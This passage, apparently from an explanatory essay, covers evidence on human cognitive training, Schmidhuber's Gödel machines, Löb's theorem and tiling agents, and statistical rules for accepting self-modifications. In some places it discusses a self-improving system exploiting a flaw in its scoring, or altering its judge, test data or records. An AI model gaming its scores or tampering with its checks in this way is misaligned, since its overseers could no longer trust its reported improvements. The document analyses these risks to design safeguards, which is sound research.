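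They also tested the proposed mechanism. If a larger working memory raises intelligence, the studies with the largest gains in working memory should also show the largest gains elsewhere, but they did not. This is stronger evidence against the theory than another null average effect would be, because it doesn't depend on how well a typical training programme works.

Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 people and included video games, music, chess and exercise games as well as working-memory training. Among adults, working-memory training improved other memory tasks by 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.15 against active controls. Typically developing children gained more, at 0.45, or 0.43 against active controls. When the analysis used only active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, far transfer was zero, with no real differences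 between programmes. Sala and colleagues call the failure of skills to generalise "an invariant of human cognition".

That goes too far, because the analysis covers only effects measured immediately after particular kinds of training, not all human learning. The exact zero is also partly a result of the method, since Sala and colleagues generally used whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero when their main test found no sign of a real effect. How tests are sorted into near and far can also affect the result. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of a later meta-analysis of music training, argues that the original left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the control groups. Using the same data file, the reanalysis found a significant benefit.

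Even so, the general pattern is hard to dispute. *Working memory training in typically developing children* found that children's gains on memory tests were proportional to the tests' similarity to the training. An October 2026 meta-analysis of older adults with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, estimated that both near and far transfer were close to zero at least 12 weeks after training stopped. Only four or five trials followed people for that long, and none had a low overall risk of bias, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

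### Twenty years of follow-up

The best case for a distant benefit comes from ACTIVE, a trial that recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. Speed training meant finding objects on a screen under increasing time pressure. The training groups had up to ten sessions over five to six weeks, and some people had booster sessions about one and three years later. After ten years, those who trained in speed or reasoning still had an advantage in the ability they had trained.

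Earlier researchers had also reported 29% less dementia in the speed-trained group at ten years, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026). In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) then traced 2,021 of the participants through insurance records. Of those with no training, 48.7% were eventually diagnosed with dementia. The table gives hazard ratios for speed training, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means that diagnoses came at a lower rate.

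| Comparison | Hazard ratio | Did chance alone decide who was in each group? |
|---|---|---|
| All speed-trained people and controls | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | Yes |
| Speed training with boosters and controls | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | No |
| Speed training without boosters and controls | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) | No |
| Speed training with and without boosters | 0.81 (0.66–1.00) | Yes, among people who completed at least eight sessions |

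The headlines reported the result in the second row. Only people who had completed at least eight of the ten initial sessions could get boosters, whereas the control group included everyone, even people who would have dropped out of training. Across the three kinds of training, 52% of people who completed fewer than eight sessions were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43% of those who completed eight or more.

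Baptiste Leurent, a statistician at University College London, made this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. He said that the only valid randomised comparisons were between each whole training group and the controls, and none of them was significant. He overlooked the comparison in the last row, which is also fair because the trial randomly chose which eligible people got boosters. It is the best evidence in the paper. The completion rule cannot explain the whole difference, because speed-trained people without boosters had also passed it and showed no advantage over the controls.

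Chance could still explain the result. The fair booster comparison is of borderline significance, and it is one of three. The other two, for memory and reasoning training, showed no clear effect. The preregistration, the public plan for the analysis, did not mention boosters. Coe and colleagues call this an oversight and point out that boosters were part of the trial from the beginning. One of them owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The result justifies a new trial of boosters, but not telling people that speed training prevents dementia. Even a firm result would be about when dementia is diagnosed, which can change without any change in the underlying disease.

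### Schooling

School is a much larger intervention. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. To account for brighter children staying in school longer, the researchers used studies that adjusted for earlier intelligence, studies of reforms that forced children to stay on, and comparisons of children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. All three types of study showed a gain, though its size varied a good deal between them.

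This doesn't contradict the null results for n-back. Thompson's trainees practised one task for about 13 hours, while a school year takes many hundreds of hours and gives practice in reading, arithmetic, reasoning and sitting tests. Much of the gain from schooling could be near transfer across many skills. It is unclear how far schooling raises a general ability and how far it teaches many of the separate skills that IQ tests sample. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to get better at those skills. Schooling is also a poor example of *self*-improvement, since teachers and governments choose the curriculum.

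### Training in rationality

Some people try to improve their judgement directly, by learning about probability and common biases and applying this to their own decisions. Many of them use LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and the Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops. In 2009 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a member of this community, argued that its methods had done little for its members' success in life. He guessed that the correlation between the methods and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. He mostly blamed *akrasia*, the failure to do what one has judged best, which stops people from benefiting from better decisions.

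Defenders replied that a tiny correlation can hide a large benefit. In a survey of Alexander's readers, the correlation between income and having arrived from LessWrong was −0.01. Adding 25% to the income of everyone in the LessWrong group would raise it only to 0.02, and their incomes would have to triple for it to reach 0.1, because incomes vary so much for other reasons. A low correlation is therefore not proof of failure, but the survey is not evidence of a 25% gain either, since a gain of that size would barely change the correlation.

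Both sides also looked at Bitcoin, which LessWrong had discussed in 2011 when a coin cost less than a dollar. Of the readers who came from LessWrong, 15% later reported making more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency. Alexander thought this was a mediocre result for people who had heard about it so early. A defender thought it was excellent, since he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had done as well. Neither compared these readers with people of similar age, income and interest in technology who had never visited the site. That comparison matters most because people choose to join such a community, and the ambition that leads them to join may also explain their later results.

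Alexander has since argued that if simple thinking techniques brought success, somebody would have found and sold them long ago. One reply is that the most profitable self-help may be the kind that doesn't work, because its customers keep coming back. Another is that some useful methods, such as the controlled trial, went undiscovered for a long time. Alexander has also said that he was criticizing promises of near-miracles, and that he objects less to the claim that a decent amount of work can make someone 10% better. That narrows the disagreement, but anecdotes and reader surveys can't settle whether a 10% effect is real.

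The best controlled evidence is about a narrower skill, forecasting. In a tournament sponsored by the US government, researchers working with Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour on probability and bias. Over four years, the trained forecasters were about 6 to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones. This is near transfer again, because the new questions were of the kind the course had prepared them for. The result shows that people can learn to reason better about a defined task, but not whether they become richer or happier.

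### Which lessons apply to programs

Regression to the mean can occur whenever a choice is based on a noisy score, so it affects programs as much as people. When an improver keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, that candidate's score probably reflects luck as well as ability, and will tend to fall on new tasks. There is also an equivalent of the completion problem in ACTIVE, because leaving out the runs that crashed makes the new version look better than it is.

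Practice effects depend on memory, so a program that keeps notes or logs from one test to the next can have them. But a developer can also restore a saved copy that has never seen the test, which nobody can do with a person. Human trials need large groups to average out differences between individuals. Copies of a program start out identical, so they avoid this problem, but tests must still be repeated because results vary by chance between runs. Expectation effects occur mostly in human subjects, but they also arise when people grade a program's work and know which version produced it.

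The lack of far transfer in human trials is a good reason to test programs for transfer, but it doesn't predict how those tests will come out. A program can replace a memory store or search routine that all of its tasks use, while a person who practises n-back can't swap their working memory for a larger one. STOP's improver did much better on 3-SAT after a search guided only by parity puzzles.

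## Asking for a proof before each change

The strictest standard for self-improvement requires a proof that a change is worth making before the system makes it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on luck, whereas a test can favour a candidate that was merely lucky. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that works this way. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to build mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

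### The machine step by step

A Gödel machine starts with ordinary software for its task, which can be any existing learning program, and a *proof searcher* that looks for worthwhile changes. The two share one computer. The searcher begins with axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning what each instruction does to the memory;
- the rewards, and what each instruction costs;
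- the environment, as far as the designer knows how it behaves;
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own software;
- the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise.

A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present time t until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

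Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at time t. A change then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher writes a program that would carry out the rewrite, along with a proof. Each line of the proof has to be an axiom, a recorded observation of the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in.
2. The machine checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*, u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁), for some moment t₁ in the near future.
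3. If there is still time before t₁, the machine sets a "switch" bit to 1 and hands control to the new program.
4. The new program can rewrite any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the proof showed that this was better according to the old one.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of any better change it would find later. Suppose today's rewrite is worth 100 points, but by waiting until tomorrow the machine would find one worth 150, and it can't have both. The target theorem for today's rewrite is then false, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms. This is why Schmidhuber calls every accepted change globally optimal.

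An accepted change is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function, the hardware's limits and the initial searcher, so it beats only the alternatives that this searcher would have found. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never contradict each other, but consistent axioms can still be false. In one of his examples, it is 8 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should leave now and work out the route later. If the axiom about closing time is false and the shops actually closed at 8, the proof is still valid, but the agent arrives too late to buy food.

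Finding proofs is also slow. The searcher tries many small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability P, which is lower for longer programs. If a program needs f steps to write its proof, the search may take about f/P steps. If the shortest suitable program has 20 instructions, chosen from a set of 32, then P is 1/32²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A computer that runs a billion billion steps per second could take 40,000 years to reach that program's first step. The machine may rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it must first use the original searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

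### A change with a proof and a change without one

Imagine a Gödel machine that looks up names in an alphabetical list of 1,023 different entries. It reads from the top, which takes 512 comparisons on average when the name is on the list. In a binary search, it would compare the name with the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. The number of entries left falls from 1,023 to 511, then 255 and so on, so ten comparisons are always enough. A proof that the machine should switch to binary search needs four parts:

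- **The answers stay the same.** Because the list is in order, the search never discards the half that contains the name.
- **The cost falls.** Suppose that, by the hardware axioms, a comparison costs 5 cycles in the old routine and 20 in the new one. The average cost of a lookup then falls from 2,560 cycles to at most 200.
- **The machine will use the routine enough.** If the rewrite itself costs 50,000 cycles, it pays for itself after 22 lookups. The axioms have to imply that at least 22 more are coming and that saved time earns reward.
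- **Waiting has no advantage.** The new version keeps the proof searcher, so it can still make other changes later.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. But if the axioms don't include the assumption that future lists will be sorted, the first part of the proof fails. Checking the order before a lookup would take 1,022 comparisons each time and eliminate the gain.

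Some good changes can't be proved to be good. Suppose a machine with an unlimited lifetime is designed to maximize its average reward per second. It spends half its time answering questions, which brings its average to 1 point per second, and the other half testing whole numbers as solutions to an equation. Finding a solution would bring in 10 points per second from then on. If the equation has no solution, the machine would do better to give up and earn 2 points per second from questions. But for any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, some equations have no solution even though this can't be proved from the axioms. If the machine is working on one of these equations, it can't rule out a solution, so it can't prove that giving up would increase its average reward.

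If the machine's life is finite, a proof does exist, consisting of a list of every number the machine would have time to try, with a demonstration that each one fails. Writing that proof would take about as long as the search, so in practice time and memory are likely to limit a Gödel machine long before Gödel's theorem does. Schmidhuber accepts both limits and says that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, humans can't do much either. Humans couldn't prove such a rewrite useful, but they could still make the improvement, since engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove.

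*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary example. An automated training loop tries a lower learning rate, which makes the adjustments to a model's weights smaller, and accuracy rises on the development data. A Gödel machine could use this result, because it may record observations as theorems and reason about them with its probability axioms. But a proof would also require axioms about future data and how training responds to them. Wu and colleagues consider such axioms and proofs too hard to obtain for complex learning systems, so they replace the proof with a statistical certificate that allows a small, fixed risk of error. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but also judges changes by testing them.

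### Why a system can't simply trust itself

The last part of the binary-search proof assumes that the changes the searcher accepts later will be good, since keeping the searcher is an advantage only if they are. To prove that they will be, the machine has to rely on its future proofs being correct.

A system can't establish this trust by predicting everything its successor will do. In an abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that a system able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and use *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about one's future versions under this restriction. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew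 how it searched and so had good reason to believe it would play to win. Similarly, a system has to prove something about *every* action its successor might take, without knowing which ones the successor will take.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. They called it the problem of *tiling agents*, because a property should repeat from each version of an agent to the next, like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent knows that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that these actions *are* safe, it needs T to prove, for every action b,

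□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

where □P is short for "T proves P". Löb's theorem prevents this. It states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. In other words, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

The proof uses three properties that *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves P, it also proves □P. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). And T proves □P → □□P. Gödel's method also provides a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or L ↔ (□L → P). The argument goes like this:

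1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. T proves L → (□L → P). By the first two conditions, it therefore proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third condition, □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore also □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves P.

If T could prove the trust statement for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, even driving off a cliff. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that system sound, but then each generation has to reason with a weaker system than the one before.

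Löb's theorem rules out only a justification of T from inside T, and doesn't show that T is unreliable. Mathematicians rely on axioms that can't prove their own consistency, and someone with stronger axioms can often prove that a weaker system is sound. If a program offers a proof, in its own logic, that everything this logic proves is true, an assessor should conclude that the logic is inconsistent, because the logic would then also prove that 0 = 1.

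### Partial ways round the obstacle

One solution is to limit what the system may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean keeping some of its code off limits. In a simple version, a fixed checker examines each finished proof as it arrives, so it needs no general theorem about future proofs. However, the protected part never improves. The same paper describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, while their reasoning never falls below a chosen strength. Even agents that rely entirely on proof can therefore sometimes get around the obstacle.

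Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

A system can also rely on probability instead of proof. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It chooses them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, such a system comes to trust its later beliefs. If it assumes that its future self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. Trusting a successor's *actions* takes further assumptions.

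*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers another possibility, an estimator that revises its estimates when it is given new arguments. It could revise an estimate on learning that a good argument exists, before seeing the argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet has a clear picture of how such an estimator would work.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their main assumption is that only an agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is an equally good plan with the same behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent chooses its whole plan in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

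An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic but harder to analyze. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. It wins $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, although pressing green both times would win more. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's choices fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even without this problem, their theorems are about stability, not improvement. Thinking takes no time or computing resources in their model, so the agent would gain nothing from a faster way to look up names.

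*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than its maker and still pursue its maker's goals. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proofs because these were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### The introspection threshold

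Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to simulate itself. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the 1940s on machines that build other machines. He thought that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar *introspection threshold* for self-improvement.

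Their program reads its own source code x and simulates it for at most T steps. An evaluator V assesses the result, and a modifier M writes the next version:

x′ = M(V(f(x)))

where f is the simulation. They claim that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine. To prove it, they replace V with a check for a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, replace M with his proof searcher, and add his axioms and utility function. The two systems then accept the same changes in the same order.

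A Gödel machine can take the form of a loop that simulates, checks and rewrites. The guarantee that its changes are optimal comes entirely from the proof requirement, not from introspection. If V is an ordinary test, the same introspective program has no such guarantee. The paper states that an introspective self-improver inevitably gives up global optimality, but it also proves that optimality carries over. That proof covers only the version with Schmidhuber's parts.

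The case for a threshold depends partly on a theorem that an introspective program can turn itself into any other program. As stated, the theorem appears to be wrong. Under the paper's definitions, a program uses its stored M and V to make each change, so it has exactly one possible successor. If M always returns the source code unchanged, the program never changes. The proof avoids this by substituting an M that works through every possible text, without explaining how the original program would get it. The proof also uses a judge that accepts everything, so even a corrected theorem would show only what a program can become, not whether it gets better.

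Zhang and colleagues also prove that a self-contained system needs a full description of itself to be able to make every possible edit to itself. That is plausible, but a system can improve without being able to make every edit. STOP, for example, rewrote its harness without changing GPT-4. It also received its source code from outside, which Zhang and colleagues would count as a lack of autonomy, but the method still worked. They conjecture that sustained improvement requires introspection, but their theorems don't prove it. Their finding that current language models lack full access to their own weights is therefore a weak reason to expect an agent with access to its own code to stop improving.

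### What cheap proofs change

Schmidhuber's early readers objected that automated theorem proving was too hard for his machine to be practical, but that objection is now much weaker. In November 2026, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they had certified a proof of the hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Because a program checks every step of the proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. A self-improving system could be organised similarly, with a powerful improver that nobody has to trust and a small proof checker that it can't alter. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal. If every self-modification has to come with a proof, people can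 establish properties of a system even as it rewrites itself.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help to decide what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement about numbers, but a claim that a system has improved is usually about the world, so proving it requires axioms that describe the world correctly.

A proof can miss a bug if its assumptions about the hardware are wrong, as happened with binary search. In 2006, the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported a bug in the version he had written for Java's standard library, though a textbook had presented a proof that the method was correct. The program found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum, but in lists of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed the largest number the 32-bit format could hold. The proof assumed that numbers could be any size. A checker with accurate hardware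 axioms would have caught the error, but someone has to write those axioms. Schmidhuber also notes that physical hardware makes mistakes, so a realistic machine could at best prove that a statement is true with some probability.

Proof works best for changes that should leave a program's behaviour the same but use fewer resources, such as a faster sorting routine. The old program then serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. An assessor can reasonably ask for a proof that the answers haven't changed and then measure the speed on real hardware. A proof can also show that a rewrite doesn't alter the judge or never touches files outside a certain folder, although this makes the change safer, but not necessarily better.

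Most changes developers hope for are meant to alter behaviour. A proof that a new version of a coding assistant is better would need axioms that describe the requests programmers will make and what counts as a good answer to each. If the axioms described an automatic score instead, the machine could prove that a change raises the score, even if the change does so by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

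## Asking for a test: how much data is enough

When nobody can prove that a change is worth making, the judge can test it. The results depend partly on luck, so the judge needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. A stricter rule accepts fewer useless or harmful changes, but it also rejects more real improvements and requires more tests.

### Undoing changes that didn't pay off

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that changes itself freely and undoes changes that aren't followed by faster reward. The system earns reward over one continuous life and saves the information needed to reverse each modification. From time to time, its success-story algorithm calculates the rate of reward from each surviving modification to the present. This rate must be higher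 for each modification than for the one before it, and the rate for the earliest must exceed the rate over the system's whole life. If either condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest modification and checks again.

Suppose a system makes change A after 100 hours, when it has earned 100 points, and change B after 200 hours, when it has earned 300. After 300 hours it has 380 points. It has averaged 1.27 points an hour overall, 1.4 since A and 0.8 since B, so it undoes B and keeps A.

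A's rate includes everything that has happened since A, so a change that helped only by making later changes possible can survive. This matters for the systems in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, which can also modify how they modify themselves. Every acceptance is provisional, so the algorithm can correct its mistakes. But it doesn't run the old version alongside the new one for comparison. If the tasks get easier after hour 200, B looks good whether or not it helped, just as the customers of the invented brain-training company seemed to improve even without help from the course.

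### Luck from picking the best

A simpler rule is to score each candidate on a small set of tasks and keep it if the score goes up. Suppose a program solves half of all tasks, and an improver writes 100 variants that are exactly as good. The judge tests each variant on 200 tasks. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant appears to solve about 59% of tasks. The 9-point gain is due to luck, and on new tasks the variant would solve about 50%.

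The illusion grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 5 points with 10 variants to 11 points with 1,000. It shrinks slowly as the judge adds tasks, so with 100 variants, the judge would have to test each one on about 16,000 tasks to get the illusion below 1 point.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a system that applies the simple rule round after round. Small language models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. In one experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large gain was available. Using the same 40 problems every time, the system accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and the weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it began. The exact percentages are uncertain because 120 problems are too few to detect a gain of a point or two.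 The fresh test also switched off the randomness in the answers, so it measured something slightly different from what the rule measured. Even so, a system that accepts 15 edits to its instructions without improving is plainly responding to noise.

### Evidence as a winning streak

ZayxShawn's alternative is a betting game. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same problems, and the judge ignores those that both solve or both fail. The judge starts with 1 unit of money and, on each remaining problem, bets half of what it has that the candidate solved it. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The judge accepts the candidate if it reaches 20 units, which can happen after as few as eight wins.

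If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning 1 unit into 20, however long the game lasts. The judge can therefore check the results after every problem and stop as soon as they are clear, which would not be safe with an ordinary significance test.

In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction for the improver to find and remove. The betting test accepted the removal, which was the one real improvement, and no other edits. It used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. When the instruction was less harmful and removing it was worth only 18 points, the betting test gained 14 of them, while the simple rule gained all 18 but also accepted some bad edits.

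The 1 in 20 limit applies to each candidate separately. If an improver proposes 100 worthless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. The limit also assumes that the test problems did not influence the candidate, which is doubtful when every round uses the same 40 problems.

### One error budget for the whole run

In the Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues limit the error for the whole run instead. The chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement must be no more than δ, say 5%. A round works like this:

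1. The improver proposes changes and can screen them on development tasks as often as it likes.
2. The judge freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It numbers the attempt k and sets aside an error allowance α(k) before it sees any results.
4. The two versions attempt the same fresh tasks. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes the test at level α(k).
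5. The judge records the attempt. The allowance stays spent even if the candidate failed or the test crashed.

One suitable allowance for the kth attempt is α(k) = δ/[k(k+1)]. With δ = 0.05, this gives 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first k allowances add up to δ × k/(k+1), which is always less than δ.

The theorem states that the chance of accepting even one non-improvement, over any number of attempts, is at most δ. The proof is short:

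1. If the candidate in attempt k is not an improvement, the test accepts it with probability at most α(k), whatever happened in earlier attempts.
2. The probability that attempt k has such a candidate *and* accepts it is therefore at most α(k).
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.
4. The allowances add up to no more than δ, so the chance of any such acceptance is at most δ.

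The third step doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the improver can learn from every earlier result. But the first step fails if the improver has seen the confirmation results before choosing the candidate. A developer breaks the rule by testing, adjusting the candidate and extending the same test, or by restarting the program and counting from attempt 1 again. The candidate must also be unable to alter the scoring, the test data or the record of attempts.

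The judge must install the same version it tested. If a model trained with a lower learning rate passes, the judge may adopt that model, but that result wouldn't show that lower learning rates work better in general. Testing that claim would require each observation to be a new pair of training runs.

If the goal also stays fixed, the probability that effectiveness never falls during the run is at least 1 − δ. Effectiveness may not rise either, because a judge that rejects every change also satisfies the theorem. The theorem limits how often the judge accepts bad changes, but not how bad those changes can be.

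### What the stricter rules gain and cost

Wu and colleagues simulated a program that estimates the area under 36 different curves by cutting each into slices. The improver proposed using more or fewer slices, and the score was the share of curves for which the estimate was close enough. The workload is so small that the true effect of every change is known. Each of 2,000 runs lasted 40 rounds. A quick screen compared the program with and without each proposed change on eight randomly chosen curves, and the two stricter rules then tested promising changes on up to 1,024 more.

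| Rule | Runs that accepted a non-improvement | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a test at 5% for each attempt | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then the Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

All the runs that went wrong under the quick screen accepted at least one harmful change, but the average final score was only about 2 points lower, presumably because later changes repaired much of the damage. The stricter rules needed eight or nine times as many tests. The flat 5% test did as well as the shrinking allowances with slightly fewer tests, so this simulation supports confirming a candidate on fresh tasks but doesn't specifically support the whole-run budget. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate estimates, the quick screen made no errors and reached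 the same final score as the other two rules.

Another simulation, with invented gains and losses, is less favourable to the budget. The flat 5% test accepted a non-improvement in 3.4 to 4% of runs, compared with 0.15 to 0.2% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. But nearly all the errors the Statistical Gödel Machine avoided were changes with no effect, and it missed more of the useful changes. In one setting where all available gains were small, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 under the flat test. Part of the shortfall came from a betting test that was poor at detecting small gains.

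A whole-run budget therefore makes most sense when a single bad change would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. If the developer can easily restore an earlier version, it may be worth accepting a few useless changes to keep more of the good ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on a real image classifier. In each round they trained three copies at different learning rates and tested the most promising one on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. In the first test, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the candidate replaced the incumbent. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in the test only it was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the judge rejected it. On separate images, the accepted model scored 77.4%, compared with 65.4% for the original. This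 was an easy case because the first gain was large and the second was close to zero.

### How many tests to ask for

The number of tests depends on the size of the gain, the error allowance and how often the judge can afford to miss a real improvement. Wu and colleagues give a number that is always sufficient for one simple test. If μ is the true gain, α the allowance and β the acceptable chance of missing the gain, the judge needs

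n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

paired tests. Take a true gain of 5 points, so that μ = 0.05, with δ = 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, so that β = 0.2. On the first attempt α is 0.025. The two square roots are 1.92 and 1.27, their sum squared is 10.17, and 2/μ² is 800, so the judge needs about 8,100 paired tests. On the tenth attempt α is 0.00045, and the number rises to about 13,100.

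This bound is loose because it covers the worst case, in which the two versions get different results on every task. Real versions usually agree on most tasks. Suppose the candidate alone solves 10% of tasks, the incumbent alone solves 5%, and they agree on the other 85%. The judge can use an exact paired test, as in the image experiment. This test counts only the tasks on which the versions differ and computes the probability that a fair coin would favour the candidate at least that strongly. The last column shows roughly how many tasks the test needs, including those on which the versions agree.

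| Attempt | Error allowance | Enough by the general bound | Needed by the exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 8,100 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 1,700 |

If the versions disagreed on half of all tasks, the exact test would need about 1,600 on the first attempt, still far fewer than 8,100.

The number of tests needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. Going from the first attempt to the hundredth roughly doubles the number under the general bound and triples or quadruples it under the exact test. Looking for a gain of 1 point instead of 5 multiplies the general bound by 25, to about 203,000 tests. The easy gains in self-improvement tend to come first, so later gains are likely to be smaller and need many more tests to detect.

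SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so in this example the whole benchmark is just about enough to confirm one 5-point gain on the first attempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by comparison, ran for 80 rounds. A judge can reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample from the pool for every attempt, as Wu and colleagues did with their images. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

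A cap on the number of tests per attempt can also make a real improvement unlikely to be accepted. In the simulation with invented gains, which capped each attempt at 512 tests, the betting test had a 4.6% chance of accepting a change worth 0.1 (on a scale from −1 to 1) on the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance, so a better formula could not have solved the problem without more data.

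Wu and colleagues prove that if results are of this kind, the cap is fixed and the error allowances add up to a finite budget, the judge will accept only finitely many changes, even if the improver keeps finding good ones forever. Earlier work on approving changes to medical software had already described this loss of power. The theorem doesn't predict when the last acceptance comes, and its limit on the number of acceptances is extremely large. Still, later attempts need more tests than earlier ones, and a long series of rejections may mean that the judge has run out of error allowance while the improver is still finding good changes.

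### When the system can enlarge what it may become

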